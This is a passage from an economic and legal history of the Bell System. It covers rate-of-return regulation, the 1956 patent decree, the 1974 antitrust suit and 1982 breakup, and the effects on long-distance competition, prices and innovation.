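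Janson and Yoo conclude that governments have trouble overseeing industries that change quickly and need a lot of capital. Federal control of the telephones is weak evidence for this, because the government hardly tried to manage them. Investigators for the Federal Communications Commission's inquiry into AT&T blamed the contract, which the company had proposed, and pointed out that the same people ran the system before, during and after federal control. The investigators were not neutral, but the terms of the contract support them. The government took on the company's risks without staff who could run the network or check what the company told it. The Atomic Energy Commission later relied on contractors too, but it owned the plants they ran.

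### How commissions set prices

After 1919 the country returned to regulation, mostly by the states. By 1920 almost every state had a commission that regulated telephone service. A 1910 federal law had given the Interstate Commerce Commission authority over long-distance rates, but as late as 1930 fewer than one call in 200 crossed a state line.

The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to regulate interstate service. The Act treated telephone companies as common carriers, which must serve everyone on published terms and may not discriminate unfairly between customers. Congress did not expect the FCC to promote competition, because most people then regarded the telephone as a natural monopoly.

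Commissions generally used a method called rate-of-return regulation. They added up what a company spent and allowed it a percentage on the money it had invested:

allowed revenue = operating costs + (allowed rate × capital base)

Operating costs include wages, taxes and depreciation. The capital base is the value of the company's wires, buildings and equipment. Suppose a company has operating costs of $60 million and a capital base of $100 million, and the commission allows it to earn 8 percent on that base. The company may collect $60 million plus $8 million, or $68 million, and the commission approves prices that should bring in that amount.

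In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that limiting a company's profit to a percentage of its capital can encourage it to invest too much. If regulators allow a return of 8 percent and investors would accept 6 percent, the company earns an extra 2 percent on every dollar of capital. It therefore gains by using more capital, even when there is a cheaper way to do the job.

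For example, the company could handle more calls by hiring operators for $3 million a year or by buying machinery for $40 million. The machinery would depreciate by $2 million a year, and raising the $40 million at 6 percent would cost another $2.4 million a year, for a total of $4.4 million a year.

| $ million a year | Operators | Machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Real cost, including the return investors require | 3.0 | 4.4 |
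| Extra revenue the commission allows | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Extra profit | 0 | 0.8 |

The operators cost less, but the company makes more profit with the machinery because it may collect $2 million a year for depreciation plus 8 percent of $40 million. Its customers pay $2.2 million a year more than they need to.

The incentive disappears if the allowed rate of return equals what investors require, and reverses if it is lower. It also weakens when a commission seldom reviews prices, because the company keeps any savings until the next review. Economists who looked for the effect in electric utilities got mixed results. Bell did not always prefer machines to people, since it began installing mechanical switches only in the 1920s.

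A commission that wants to prevent over-investment has to know what return investors require, what equipment should cost and which equipment is necessary. Most of that information came from the company it regulated. The local Bell companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, which AT&T owned but which was outside rate regulation. If Western Electric raised its price for some equipment by $10 million, the local company's capital base would rise by the same amount. At an 8 percent return, customers would pay another $800,000 a year, plus depreciation, and Western Electric would keep the $10 million.

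Picker (2019), in *The Arc of Monopoly*, identifies this fear as a main reason the government later tried to separate Western Electric from AT&T. A state commission could examine the local company's accounts, but it was much harder to tell whether the company had overpaid for a switchboard. Even federal investigators began at a large disadvantage. In 1937, the FCC's staff published AT&T's internal papers on the wartime takeover, most of which had been unavailable to the public for eighteen years.

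### What the monopoly paid for and what it kept out

By the mid-1950s most American homes had a telephone. The Bell System deserves some of the credit, because a company with a secure income could build lines that would take years to pay for themselves. But the telephone network had grown fastest, in proportion to its size, under competition, and independent companies had wired many rural areas first.

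Janson and Yoo trace the modern idea of universal service, with affordable telephones everywhere, to the year of federal control. Burleson tried to run the telephones like the mail, with standard rates across the country. But the Wisconsin official told Congress in 1919 that standard rates could make rural telephones more expensive, since city service cost more to provide.

The monopoly also paid for Bell Labs, which AT&T founded in 1925. In 1950 it employed 6,000 people, a third of them scientists and engineers (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*). Its researchers invented the transistor in 1947 and the silicon-based solar cell in 1954, and in 1948 one of them developed information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. When the laboratory opened, nobody knew which branches of science would be useful for telephones. Bell could afford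 basic research because a company of its size had a good chance of using the results somewhere, and regulators let it recover the cost from customers.

Outside inventors had much less opportunity. Western Electric made more than 90 percent of the country's telecommunications equipment, and the local Bell companies refused to connect any telephone that it had not made. A company with a better telephone therefore had almost nobody to sell it to. An FCC investigation in 1934 found that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used only 4,225. Some of the unused patents may have had no application in telephones, but competitors complained that Bell refused to license patents they needed.

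### The 1949 suit and the Defense Department

The FCC reported in 1938 that AT&T had engaged in monopolistic practices, but the Second World War delayed any response. On January 14, 1949, the Justice Department sued AT&T and Western Electric for monopolizing telephone equipment. It wanted the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. It also wanted the court to make the local Bell companies buy equipment through competitive bidding and make Bell license its patents at reasonable prices. Attorney General Tom Clark argued that AT&T's size and structure made it almost impossible for regulators to control.

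The government also depended on the company it was suing. Bell Labs had worked on about a thousand military projects during the war, including radar and machines for scrambling secret messages. Later in 1949 Western Electric took over management of the Sandia weapons laboratory for the Atomic Energy Commission.

Watzinger and colleagues, relying mainly on a 1959 congressional inquiry, describe how the Defense Department intervened. In early 1952 it helped AT&T get the case frozen because of the Korean War. After Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, AT&T lobbied the government to drop the case. Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked the company to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". In June 1954 AT&T submitted a list whose only major concession was to license its patents for reasonable fees. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson told Brownell that separating Western Electric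 from Bell would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". In December 1955 the Justice Department agreed to settle on broadly the terms AT&T had suggested.

Investors seem to have expected this. In early 1954 AT&T's shares gained about 11 percent relative to those of other large companies. The largest jump came in March, at the time of a memorandum about a meeting between Brownell and Bell's managers.

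The Defense Department had some reason to worry, because dividing Western Electric into three could have disrupted military work. But an independent Western Electric could still have made radar and managed Sandia. Much of this work was secret, so few outsiders could judge whether it required AT&T to own Western Electric. Unlike an ordinary customer, the secretary of defense could also appeal directly to the attorney general, who was in charge of the case.

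This kind of protection can grow as a government gives its most difficult work to the company with the best laboratory, because each contract makes the government more reluctant to break the company up. But the protection has limits. The Defense Department objected again after the Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, but that case ended in a breakup.

### The 1956 decree and the free patents

On January 24, 1956, AT&T and the government settled through a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its existing patents without charge and its future patents at reasonable prices. It also had to stay out of any business other than telecommunications.

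The congressional inquiry called the decree "devoid of merit" because it left Western Electric as the exclusive supplier to the local Bell companies. In 1954, Stanley Barnes, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, described patent licensing as "only good window dressing". He later defended the settlement, arguing that confining AT&T to a regulated industry was enough to prevent excessive prices.

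The decree made 7,820 patents free, about 1.3 percent of American patents in force. Watzinger and colleagues used them to study whether a dominant company's patents hold back other inventors. The case suits the question because the decree changed access to the patents without changing the structure of the telephone industry, and because 58 percent of the patents were mainly useful in other industries, where Bell did not sell products.

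Patent applicants must cite the earlier patents they build on, so Watzinger and colleagues counted how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. They compared 4,533 Bell patents published before 1949, when the suit began, with 70,180 patents from other owners. Each comparison patent came from the same year and field as a Bell patent and had received the same number of citations up to 1949.

From 1949 to 1954 the two groups received almost equal numbers of citations. Bell's patents began to receive more in 1955, after AT&T had proposed the licensing terms, and the gap closed around 1960, when many of the patents were expiring. During those years each Bell patent received about 0.135 citations a year from other companies, compared with an expected 0.115. The increase was 17 percent but small in absolute terms, at one extra citation a year for every fifty patents. If the effect was the same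 for all 7,820 patents, they received roughly 940 extra citations in total.

About 70 percent of the increase came from small, new companies and individual inventors. Their citations rose by 32 percent, compared with 6 percent for everyone else. Before the decree, Bell had preferred to exchange licences with companies that had useful patents, and new companies had little to offer.

General Electric, Westinghouse and the Radio Corporation of America already had access to Bell's patents through an earlier agreement, and the decree did not give them free licences. They did not cite Bell's patents more often after the decree, and neither did a fourth company that already shared patents with Bell. This makes it less likely that other companies' citations rose because Bell's patents had become more useful for some other reason. Bell built on its old patents slightly less than before, but the decline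 was much smaller than the increase among other companies.

Almost none of the increase came from telecommunications. A manufacturer could now use Bell's telephone patents for free, but the local Bell companies still bought from Western Electric. A witness told Congress that a patent licence was useless without a market for the product. In other industries, Bell did not control the customers, so a new company using its patents could find buyers.

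Citations are an imperfect measure of invention. Patent examiners add some of them, and an inventor may cite a free patent in work that would have existed anyway. The study's estimate of $5.7 billion for the value of the extra inventions is therefore an upper limit. The explanation for telecommunications rests on a single industry, but it fits what Barnes and the witness had said at the time, and Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion in the journal version of the study.

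The decree mattered less for Bell's most famous patents, those on the transistor, than for the others, because AT&T had been holding symposia on the transistor and licensing it since the early 1950s. Picker gives several possible reasons why AT&T shared the technology, including military contracts that required Bell to share information and a wish to look cooperative while the suit was pending. The final cut in royalties seems to have made little difference to how widely companies used the transistor.

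Picker is more concerned about the ban on entering other businesses. The decree kept AT&T from using telephone revenue to undercut computer companies, but it also shut out AT&T itself, which may have been the most technically advanced potential competitor. Nobody can know how well AT&T would have done in computers. By 1967 press reports gave IBM about 70 percent of the computer market, and in January 1969 the Justice Department sued IBM for monopolizing it.

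## The 1974 antitrust suit and the terms of the breakup

After the 1956 decree, AT&T still owned most of the country's local telephone networks, the long-distance lines between them and the factories that equipped both. Over the next two decades, new technology and official rulings let other companies sell long-distance service and telephones. These companies still had to connect to AT&T's local networks, and the Justice Department's second suit was about how AT&T used its control of those connections.

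### New rivals

Microwave radio carries calls from tower to tower, so a company can connect two cities without laying a cable. Around 1960 the FCC began letting large organisations build microwave networks for their own use. AT&T responded in 1961 with a bulk discount called Telpak. A customer could lease up to 240 circuits for $85 a mile each month, or about 35 cents per circuit, according to *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (Cudahy, 1983), an appeals court opinion in a private suit.

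In 1963 the company that became MCI asked the FCC for permission to build a microwave route between Chicago and St. Louis and lease private lines on it to businesses. AT&T opposed the application, and the FCC did not approve it until 1969. Other companies then applied, and in 1971 the FCC opened specialised services of this kind to competition. MCI had raised $110 million by June 1972.

In October 1974 MCI filed a tariff for Execunet, a service that let anyone with a telephone dial a code and make an ordinary long-distance call over MCI's network. The FCC ordered MCI to stop because the agency had authorised it to offer only private lines, but a federal appeals court set that order aside in 1977.

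The market for telephones opened in a similar way. In 1956 an appeals court sided with the makers of the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that others in the room could not overhear. In 1968 the FCC ruled for the Carterfone, a cradle that connected a telephone handset to a mobile radio. The agency struck down AT&T's general ban on outside equipment but let the company set reasonable technical standards.

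AT&T then required customers to rent a protective device from it before they could attach their own equipment. Harold Greene, the federal judge who heard the government's suit without a jury, reviewed evidence about these devices in *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co.* (1981). Witnesses testified that the devices were expensive, often arrived late and were unnecessary. The FCC later replaced the requirement with technical certification, and the network kept working.

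### The government's theory

The Justice Department sued on November 20, 1974. According to its *Complaint*, the Bell System served 82 percent of American telephones in 1973 and carried at least part of more than 90 percent of interstate calls. It also collected about 90 percent of the revenue from private lines, two years after the FCC opened that business to competition.

The government had to prove that AT&T had monopoly power, meaning the power to control prices or exclude competitors, and that it had deliberately acquired or maintained that power, because size alone was not illegal. The case rested on the local networks. A long-distance company could build its own towers, but each call still had to start and finish on a local line, which usually belonged to AT&T. Courts use the term "essential facility" for something that competitors must use and cannot reasonably duplicate, and its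 owner must give them access on fair terms. AT&T also sold long-distance service, so it had a reason to refuse.

The second part of the theory concerned hidden costs. Suppose AT&T's private lines cost $100 million a year to run, and AT&T records $30 million of that as a cost of ordinary telephone service. Regulators let it recover the $30 million from ordinary customers, who have no alternative. AT&T can then charge its private-line customers $75 million and make $5 million, while an equally efficient competitor that charged the same prices would lose $25 million.

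In conventional predatory pricing, a company loses money now and hopes to recover it after its rivals have gone. The Justice Department argued, under a new legal theory, that AT&T could recover the money immediately from a different service. AT&T objected that the government had not shown that any price was below cost. Greene let the claim continue because a regulated company with several services had more opportunity to recover losses this way than an ordinary firm, but he warned that he might eventually require proof of conventional predatory pricing. One witness accused AT&T of "price-based costing", or choosing a price first and then finding costs to justify it.

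### Refused connections

General Electric leased a nationwide private telephone network from AT&T. It wanted to replace the network gradually, starting with its own switch and microwave links and connecting them to the parts it still leased. AT&T's rules allowed such a connection only on a customer's premises where calls began or ended. General Electric therefore had to either lease the entire network or build all of it itself. The rule stopped a customer or a new carrier from starting small, though it did not formally forbid competition.

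The government also presented evidence about foreign exchange lines, which connect an office in one city to the local switch in another so that people in the second city can reach the office with a local call. AT&T refused to connect these lines for MCI, arguing that the FCC's 1971 decision covered only direct lines between two points. Cudahy thought the decision was far from clear, so AT&T's reading was at least possible, though its conduct afterwards is harder to defend.

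In August 1973, while still negotiating with MCI, AT&T decided to file its connection terms with 49 state commissions instead of the FCC, which made them much harder for MCI to challenge. It did not tell MCI, and it broke off negotiations after MCI found out by accident. On December 31 a federal court ordered AT&T to provide the connections, and AT&T complied. An appeals court reversed that order on April 15, 1974. The next day AT&T told its local companies to disconnect MCI's customers on 24 hours' notice, although the FCC had warned that this would break the law. A week later the FCC ordered AT&T to provide the connections, and AT&T did so within ten days.

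AT&T could also use prices to obstruct competitors. After the courts allowed MCI's Execunet service, AT&T filed a tariff that would have charged MCI three and a half times as much as before for what Greene considered substantially the same connections. Negotiations reduced this to about one and a half times the old rate, effective April 1979.

MCI won its own suit in 1980, and the court tripled the jury's $600 million award to $1.8 billion. The appeals court upheld some of the jury's findings, rejected others and ordered a new trial on damages.

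### AT&T's defence

AT&T argued that the telephone network was a natural monopoly and needed a single manager. Faulty equipment on one line could harm service for other people, and engineers had to plan switches and long-distance routes together. The company said that if the local companies had to treat every long-distance carrier exactly like AT&T's own, they would face conflicting demands and could not coordinate properly with any of them. Greene accepted part of this argument. He ruled that the law did not require absolutely equal access where it was impractical, but that AT&T had to justify any differences in access.

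AT&T's economic argument was that competitors would engage in "creamskimming", serving only the routes that were cheapest to run. AT&T charged the same rate per mile on busy and quiet routes, although busy routes cost less per call. Suppose a call costs 20 cents on a busy route and 60 cents on a quiet one, and three-quarters of calls use the busy route. A uniform price of 30 cents covers the total cost. A competitor that serves only the busy route can charge 25 cents and make a profit. If it takes all that traffic, AT&T has to charge 60 cents on the quiet route or find the money elsewhere. AT&T said that revenue from long-distance, city and business customers kept prices down for local, rural and residential ones.

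The problem was real, but AT&T could have charged less on busy routes instead of refusing connections. In February 1973, a month after MCI announced its plans for a national network, AT&T proposed doing this for private lines. It argued that for ordinary calls, the FCC had endorsed uniform rates to keep service affordable everywhere. Greene found no direct FCC rule against charging by route, and he thought the FCC had clearly begun to favour competition by the mid-1970s.

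AT&T's broadest defence was that the FCC had permitted the conduct the government called illegal. Greene left open the difficult question this raised. Requiring AT&T to connect a competitor before the FCC had considered the matter could undermine the FCC's work, but if obeying the FCC was always enough, regulated companies would in practice be exempt from antitrust law. Greene did rule that AT&T's attempts to persuade the FCC were mostly protected political activity. The exception was its opposition to a data network planned by the company Datran. AT&T told the FCC that the plan's feasibility was doubtful, but in internal papers it described the plan as "carefully planned" and "well financed".

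In September 1981 Greene refused to dismiss the case and wrote that the evidence so far showed violations of the law. But AT&T was still presenting its defence, for which it eventually called about 250 witnesses. The parties settled less than two weeks before the trial was due to finish, so Greene never decided whether AT&T had broken the law.

### Was the Bell System a natural monopoly?

Economists continued to argue after the settlement about AT&T's main defence, that the Bell System was a natural monopoly. David Evans and James Heckman (1984) used annual figures from 1947 to 1977 to estimate how Bell's costs varied with the amount of local and long-distance service it provided, then calculated what two smaller firms would have spent to provide the same service. They rejected the natural monopoly claim. Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Toshiyuki Sueyoshi (1988) reached the opposite conclusion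 from the same data.

To fit the cost curve, Evans and Heckman used conventional statistical regression, while Charnes, Cooper and Sueyoshi used goal programming, which let them restrict the curve's shape. The choice of method mattered because the data contained so little information. They covered only one company, with one observation per year. Over those three decades, its output grew while its technology improved, so it is hard to tell whether a fall in cost per call came from size or from better equipment. The smaller firms existed only in the calculations, so a modest change in the curve could reverse the answer.

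These studies do not settle whether the breakup was wise, because they compared the Bell System with two smaller firms that each provided both local and long-distance service, whereas the settlement separated the two services. Separating them could raise costs if they were cheaper to run together, even if neither was a natural monopoly on its own. But it could make sense if only local service was a natural monopoly. Testing whether the company as a whole was a natural monopoly could not distinguish between these cases.

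### The Defense Department objects again

Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981, days after the trial opened. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, opposed the suit. AT&T submitted as evidence a Defense Department paper, which argued that a breakup would threaten military communications and national security. Greene was angry at what he saw as interference by the executive branch, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, which relies mainly on a book by the journalist Steve Coll.

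The Commerce Department was also opposed. Its officials thought the country needed an intact AT&T to compete with Japan, and its secretary wanted Congress to decide telecommunications policy. A task force that included both departments, but not the Justice Department, formally recommended that Reagan order the case dropped.

The decision fell to William Baxter, a former law professor who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division. He continued the suit because he thought AT&T could use its steady income from regulated local service to subsidise its other businesses. The attorney general, William French Smith, supported him, mainly because he resented other departments interfering in the Justice Department's work.

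A similar objection in the 1950s had succeeded with an attorney general who wanted to end the earlier case. (In *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (1982), Greene notes that AT&T itself had prepared the defence secretary's letter.) The outcome in 1981 therefore seems to have depended partly on who held office and how well they got on, as well as the merits of the security argument. The final settlement did address one military concern by requiring the local companies to provide a single point of contact for national security and emergencies.

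### Why AT&T settled

Greene's ruling in September 1981 convinced AT&T's lawyers that they might lose. The company had hoped for a favourable law, but a bill that passed the Senate in October met strong opposition in the House. AT&T's executives most wanted to keep Western Electric and Bell Labs. The local companies were less profitable, and giving them up would let the company escape the 1956 decree, which kept it out of computers.

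The two sides announced a settlement on January 8, 1982. They tried to present it to a New Jersey court as a change to the 1956 decree, arguing that this would avoid a public review of the terms. Greene called their reasoning "disingenuous", took control of both cases and received more than six hundred comments on the settlement.

He considered two main alternatives. Separating Western Electric and Bell Labs from AT&T would have left AT&T able to obstruct long-distance rivals, where the government's evidence was strongest, and might have damaged research. A court order against specific abuses would have been difficult to write, because there was evidence that AT&T switched tactics whenever regulators or courts blocked one. It would also have been difficult to enforce. Two former heads of the FCC bureau responsible for AT&T testified that the agency had never been able to regulate the company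 effectively.

Greene also had a political reason, which did not depend on proof of misconduct. He did not want one company to control such an important industry. He thought AT&T's managers had generally been careful not to take advantage of their position, but that nobody could guarantee their successors would be.

### The terms of the decree

Greene entered the decree on August 24, 1982. He approved the detailed reorganisation plan a year later, and it took effect on January 1, 1984, according to the Congressional Research Service (1984). AT&T gave up 22 local companies, which became part of seven regional ones. The decree did not set the number of regional companies. It provided for AT&T's shareholders to receive shares in the new companies, so the businesses stayed in private hands.

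The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) divided the business as follows.

| | Regional companies | AT&T |
|---|---|---|
| Main assets | Local lines and switches | Long-distance network, Western Electric, Bell Labs |
| New or continued freedoms | Could sell telephones and publish the Yellow Pages | Could enter computing and other businesses closed to it since 1956 |
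| Restrictions | No long-distance or information services, and no manufacturing of telephone equipment | Could not buy the local companies, or publish electronically over its own lines for at least seven years |

The regional companies could carry calls only within defined areas, which generally covered no more than one large metropolitan area and did not cross state lines. They had to hand calls between areas to a long-distance carrier. A regional company could enter a forbidden business only if it showed that there was no substantial possibility that it could use its local monopoly to impede competition there.

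The regional companies also had to give every long-distance carrier access "equal in type, quality, and price" to AT&T's. Customers of MCI and similar carriers had been dialling extra digits to reach them. Under the decree, customers could each choose a carrier, and the local switch would automatically send their long-distance calls to it.

Each local company had to begin offering equal access by September 1984, extend it to a third of its lines a year later, and provide it on request from every local switching office by September 1986. The decree made exceptions for some small or old switches where the cost clearly outweighed the benefit. Where a carrier still had worse access than AT&T, its charges had to reflect any difference in cost. A local company that sent out AT&T's bills had to include a notice that the two companies were not connected and that the customer could choose another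 carrier.

### Local monopolies remained

After the breakup, households still had only one local telephone company available to them, and regulators still controlled the price. Stapp (2020), in *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past*, asks how dividing a national monopoly into seven regional ones could have increased consumer choice. The division alone could not, but the decree was meant to increase choice in long-distance service and equipment by putting the local networks under owners that sold no long-distance service and made no telephones. Those owners had no obvious reason to obstruct MCI or favour Western Electric.

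The decree restricted the regional companies more tightly than AT&T because a regional company that entered the long-distance business would have had the same reason to obstruct competitors that AT&T once had. AT&T remained very large, with about 77 percent of long-distance revenue in 1981, but Greene expected new competitors to limit its power once it no longer controlled their connections.

The subsidies that AT&T had defended survived the change in ownership. Long-distance carriers now paid the regional companies access charges, which regulators could set high enough to keep local rates down. Because every carrier paid this explicit charge, the subsidy no longer required a single company to own the whole network.

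### What the FCC contributed

*A Lesson from the Landmark AT&T Breakup* (Kramer, 2022), written for the advocacy group Public Knowledge, argues that antitrust enforcement worked because of the FCC's earlier regulatory work. Over about twenty years, the agency had distinguished basic telephone service from data processing, developed standard connections for telephones and other equipment, and studied how to link competing long-distance carriers to local networks. By 1982 it was already working on access charges. Greene's court could borrow most of these definitions and rules.

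The decree supports much of this argument. Its ban on information services closely followed a distinction the FCC had spent fourteen years developing, and standard connections already let customers attach equipment made by other companies. Without such rules, a court would have had to decide for itself where a local network ended and a competitive business began. Kramer also accepts that the FCC was unwilling, and perhaps legally unable, to break up AT&T.

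Robert Crandall and Clifford Winston, whom Stapp quotes, give the breakup less credit. They attribute later competition and lower long-distance prices to equal access, which the FCC could have ordered without a lawsuit. Canada's regulator imposed equal access in 1993 without breaking up Bell Canada, and competition there developed quickly. Crandall and Winston say the FCC was trying to keep MCI out of ordinary long-distance service when the Justice Department sued. In their view, the suit overcame the FCC's anticompetitive policies rather than a monopolist's efforts to block competition.

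Their timing is doubtful. MCI had filed its Execunet tariff only a month before the suit, and according to Cudahy the FCC did not at first realise what it was. Earlier in 1974 the agency had ordered AT&T to connect MCI's private lines, though it did later try to stop Execunet. The Canadian example is good evidence that equal access can work without a breakup, but weaker evidence that the FCC could have achieved it, because AT&T had obstructed the agency's earlier rules and former FCC officials doubted that the agency could control the company. The breakup made equal access easier to enforce by reducing the local companies' incentive to discriminate.

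The decree still needed supervision. Greene's court could interpret and enforce it on its own initiative, and could modify it if the Justice Department, AT&T or one of the local companies applied. Williams, an appeals judge, recounts that the Justice Department had promised to report every three years on whether the limits on the regional companies were still necessary. After its first report, Greene received motions that together asked him to remove all those limits. NYNEX, one of the seven regional companies, also faced a criminal contempt charge before Greene for allegedly breaking the ban on long-distance and information services.

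Greene had rejected a detailed court order against AT&T partly because it would have recreated the FCC's telephone bureau inside the judiciary. But under the breakup decree, he still spent years deciding which businesses telephone companies could enter. In 1996 Congress abolished the decree and transferred his remaining authority to the FCC. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit later quoted another court's view that regulating such a fast-changing industry was "not a task well suited to the federal courts".

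## What happened after the Bell System was divided

AT&T's long-distance rivals grew after the breakup, as Judge Greene had expected, but they needed twelve years to take half of the market.

### AT&T's share of long distance

AT&T's share of long-distance carriers' revenue fell from 90.1 percent in 1984 to 44.5 percent in 1997, according to *Long Distance Market Shares* (Zolnierek, Rangos and Eisner, 1998). MCI's share rose from 4.5 to 19.4 percent and Sprint's from 2.7 to 9.7 percent. Antitrust officials measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, so a pure monopoly scores 10,000. The long-distance market's score fell from 8,155 to 2,508.

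After the breakup, AT&T's revenue rose from $34.9 billion to $39.5 billion, while the industry's revenue more than doubled. Newer carriers were helped by equal access, the decree's rule that local companies connect every carrier on the same terms. The FCC's *Trends in Telephone Service* (1996) shows that the local Bell companies converted almost half their lines to equal access in 1985 and another 40 percent over the next three years.

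The economists Shepherd and Graniere (1990) argued that AT&T also lost market share faster because regulators stopped it from matching or undercutting its rivals' prices. Shepherd expected the decline to slow or reverse once regulators lifted those restraints. It slowed a little, with AT&T's share of revenue falling by 25 percentage points in the six years to 1990 and by about 20 in the next seven. *Long Distance Market Shares* (Zolnierek, Rangos and Eisner 1999) reports that AT&T's share of interstate minutes, which includes calls it carried for other companies, levelled off and was just under 52 percent at the end of 1998.

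### Prices and access charges

The price indices in Cheilik (1999), *Reference Book of Rates, Price Indices and Expenditures for Telephone Service*, cover the fifteen years after the breakup, with the average for 1982 to 1984 set to 100.

| Consumer prices | December 1983 | December 1989 | December 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All goods and services | 101.3 | 126.1 | 163.9 |
| Local telephone service | 98.3 | 146.0 | 166.0 |
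| Calls between states | 101.3 | 70.0 | 74.6 |
| Long-distance calls within a state | 102.2 | 96.6 | 96.1 |

Adjusted for inflation, the price of calls between states fell 54 percent and the price of local service rose 4 percent. The local increase came early, with prices rising 17 percent in 1984 alone. The breakup was not the only cause, since local prices had already risen 13 percent in 1981 and 11 percent in 1982.

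Much of this was a transfer from one part of the telephone bill to another. By the early 1980s, local companies received two-thirds of the price of a long-distance call. Access charges replaced that subsidy after the breakup. The FCC then introduced a monthly fee on every line, which by 1996 was $3.50 for most homes and $6 for most businesses, and local companies had to reduce their access charges by the same amount.

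Suppose a local company has a million lines, and its customers make 50 million minutes of long-distance calls a month. A monthly fee of $3.50 per line raises $3.5 million, so the company must cut its access charge by 7 cents a minute. If carriers pass on the whole cut, a household that makes 200 minutes of calls saves $14, or $10.50 after the fee. A household that makes no long-distance calls pays $3.50 more.

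According to Cheilik's monthly figures, the price of local service rose by 4.7 percent in June 1986, while the price of calls between states fell by 5.7 percent.

Competition therefore probably does not explain most of the early price cuts. AT&T's average revenue per minute of interstate calling fell from 32 cents in 1984 to 18 cents in the mid-1990s. Two-thirds of 32 cents is about 21 cents, so cuts in access charges could account for the entire 14-cent drop. The economists William Taylor and Lester Taylor concluded that those cuts more than explained the fall in interstate prices. The timing supports their conclusion. Interstate prices fell 31 percent through the end of 1989, when the monthly fee on homes reached its full level. They then rose slightly over the next nine years, even though AT&T was still losing market share.

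List prices give another reason for doubt. In 1983 AT&T charged $5.15 for a ten-minute daytime call across about 2,455 miles, and MCI and Sprint charged $4.32. By 1989 the difference had narrowed to 5 cents. From 1993 to 1996 the three companies charged identical prices for this call and raised them from $2.50 to $3.10. The regional companies, which wanted to enter the long-distance business, accused AT&T of conspiring with its competitors. Identical prices do not prove a conspiracy, because in a market with few sellers each can match the leader's price without an agreement.

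The evidence that competition lowered prices is better for the 1990s. The carriers raised their list prices but offered more discount plans, which the price index did not fully capture. By 1998 Sprint's standard evening rate was 10 cents a minute at any distance, compared with 16 cents at AT&T. The FCC's *Statistics of the Long Distance Telecommunications Industry* (2003) puts average revenue per interstate minute, which does reflect discounts, at 8 cents in 2001. That figure reflects changes in access charges as well as competition, since the FCC had revised those charges again in *Access Charge Reform* (1997).

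Competition also indirectly gave regulators a reason to reform the old subsidy, which was hard to sustain with several carriers. AT&T could share revenue with local companies because it owned most of them, but MCI did not want to support local companies that belonged to its main rival.

Higher local prices did not reduce the share of households with a telephone, which the FCC reported at 92.9 percent in March 1988, the highest figure on record. However, the share of their budgets that the poorest fifth of households spent on telephone service rose from 2.7 percent in 1984 to 3.2 percent in 1997. Some of that increase paid for extra calls. When the FCC (1999) opened an inquiry into these charges, it aimed in part to ensure that people who made few calls shared in the benefits of its reforms.

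### Innovation after the breakup

The breakup had a clearer effect on equipment. The local companies bought 92 percent of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982. By 1986, under new owners, they bought 58 percent from it. The number of companies making telephone and telegraph apparatus rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

These figures come from Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, the main study of what the breakup did to invention. They used the patent office's classification, which divides technology into broad subclasses and then into narrower groups. They treated a group as related to telecommunications if Bell had received at least five patents in it from 1965 to 1974. This gave them 232 groups, which they compared with 6,144 other groups in the same 75 subclasses. In simplified form, they calculated

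effect = (change in patents in Bell's groups since 1981) − (change in patents in neighbouring groups since 1981).

The comparison with neighbouring groups removes the effect of anything that raised patenting across a whole subclass. It is valid only if patenting in the two sets of groups would have moved together without the breakup. It did move together from 1970 to 1981, which makes this more plausible.

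From 1982 to 1990, Bell's groups gained an average of 14.2 more patents a year in each subclass than their neighbours, an increase of 19 percent (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 31 percent). Across the 75 subclasses, this amounts to 1,065 patents a year, or 2.6 percent of all patents granted to American inventors. Companies that had never patented before accounted for 37 percent of the increase, and companies already active in the same subclass accounted for about half. Many of the firms that benefited therefore already had the skills but had lacked customers, which had also limited the value of Bell's free patents after 1956.

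Inventors also tried more approaches. The number of narrow technical categories with at least one new patent rose by 7 percent relative to the comparison groups. A monopolist can have a reason not to pursue an idea that threatens an existing product. Clarence Hickman developed an answering machine at Bell Labs in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret, fearing that customers who worried about being recorded would make fewer calls.

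Companies can file more patents without inventing more, and a new federal appeals court for patent cases opened in 1982, so Watzinger and Schnitzer also looked at research spending. Among 78 companies outside the Bell System, those in telecommunications raised this spending from about 4 to 6 percent of sales in 1983, relative to similar industries. The sample includes only companies that reported figures every year from 1976 to 1990, so it leaves out those that started or failed during that period. Software patents became easier to get in 1981, but removing software and data patents from the main comparison still left an increase of 16 percent.

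Other problems are harder to fix. If telecommunications drew engineers away from neighbouring fields, patents in those fields would have fallen and the comparison would overstate the national gain. Technology may also have been improving faster in Bell's fields than in others, since digital switching and optical fibre were advancing quickly in the 1980s. The decree separated the local companies, required equal access and let AT&T into computing all at once, so the study cannot show how much each change contributed. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar increase of 15 percent in oil patents after the courts broke up Standard Oil in 1911, but this adds only one more case.

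### The decline of Bell Labs

Many people feared that the breakup would ruin Bell Labs. To test this, Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated how many patents an undivided Bell would have filed, using a weighted mix of IBM (49 percent), Kodak (40 percent) and General Electric (11 percent) that had closely matched Bell's patenting before 1982. Afterwards, AT&T and the other companies that came out of the Bell System filed about 107 fewer patents a year than the estimate, or 24 percent fewer.

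But they filed about 16 more of the patents that later inventors cited most, an increase of 37 percent. Bell seems to have produced fewer minor patents and more important ones. This result is less certain than the one for the whole industry because it concerns a single company. The government also dropped its antitrust suit against IBM on the day it announced the AT&T settlement, which may have changed how IBM behaved.

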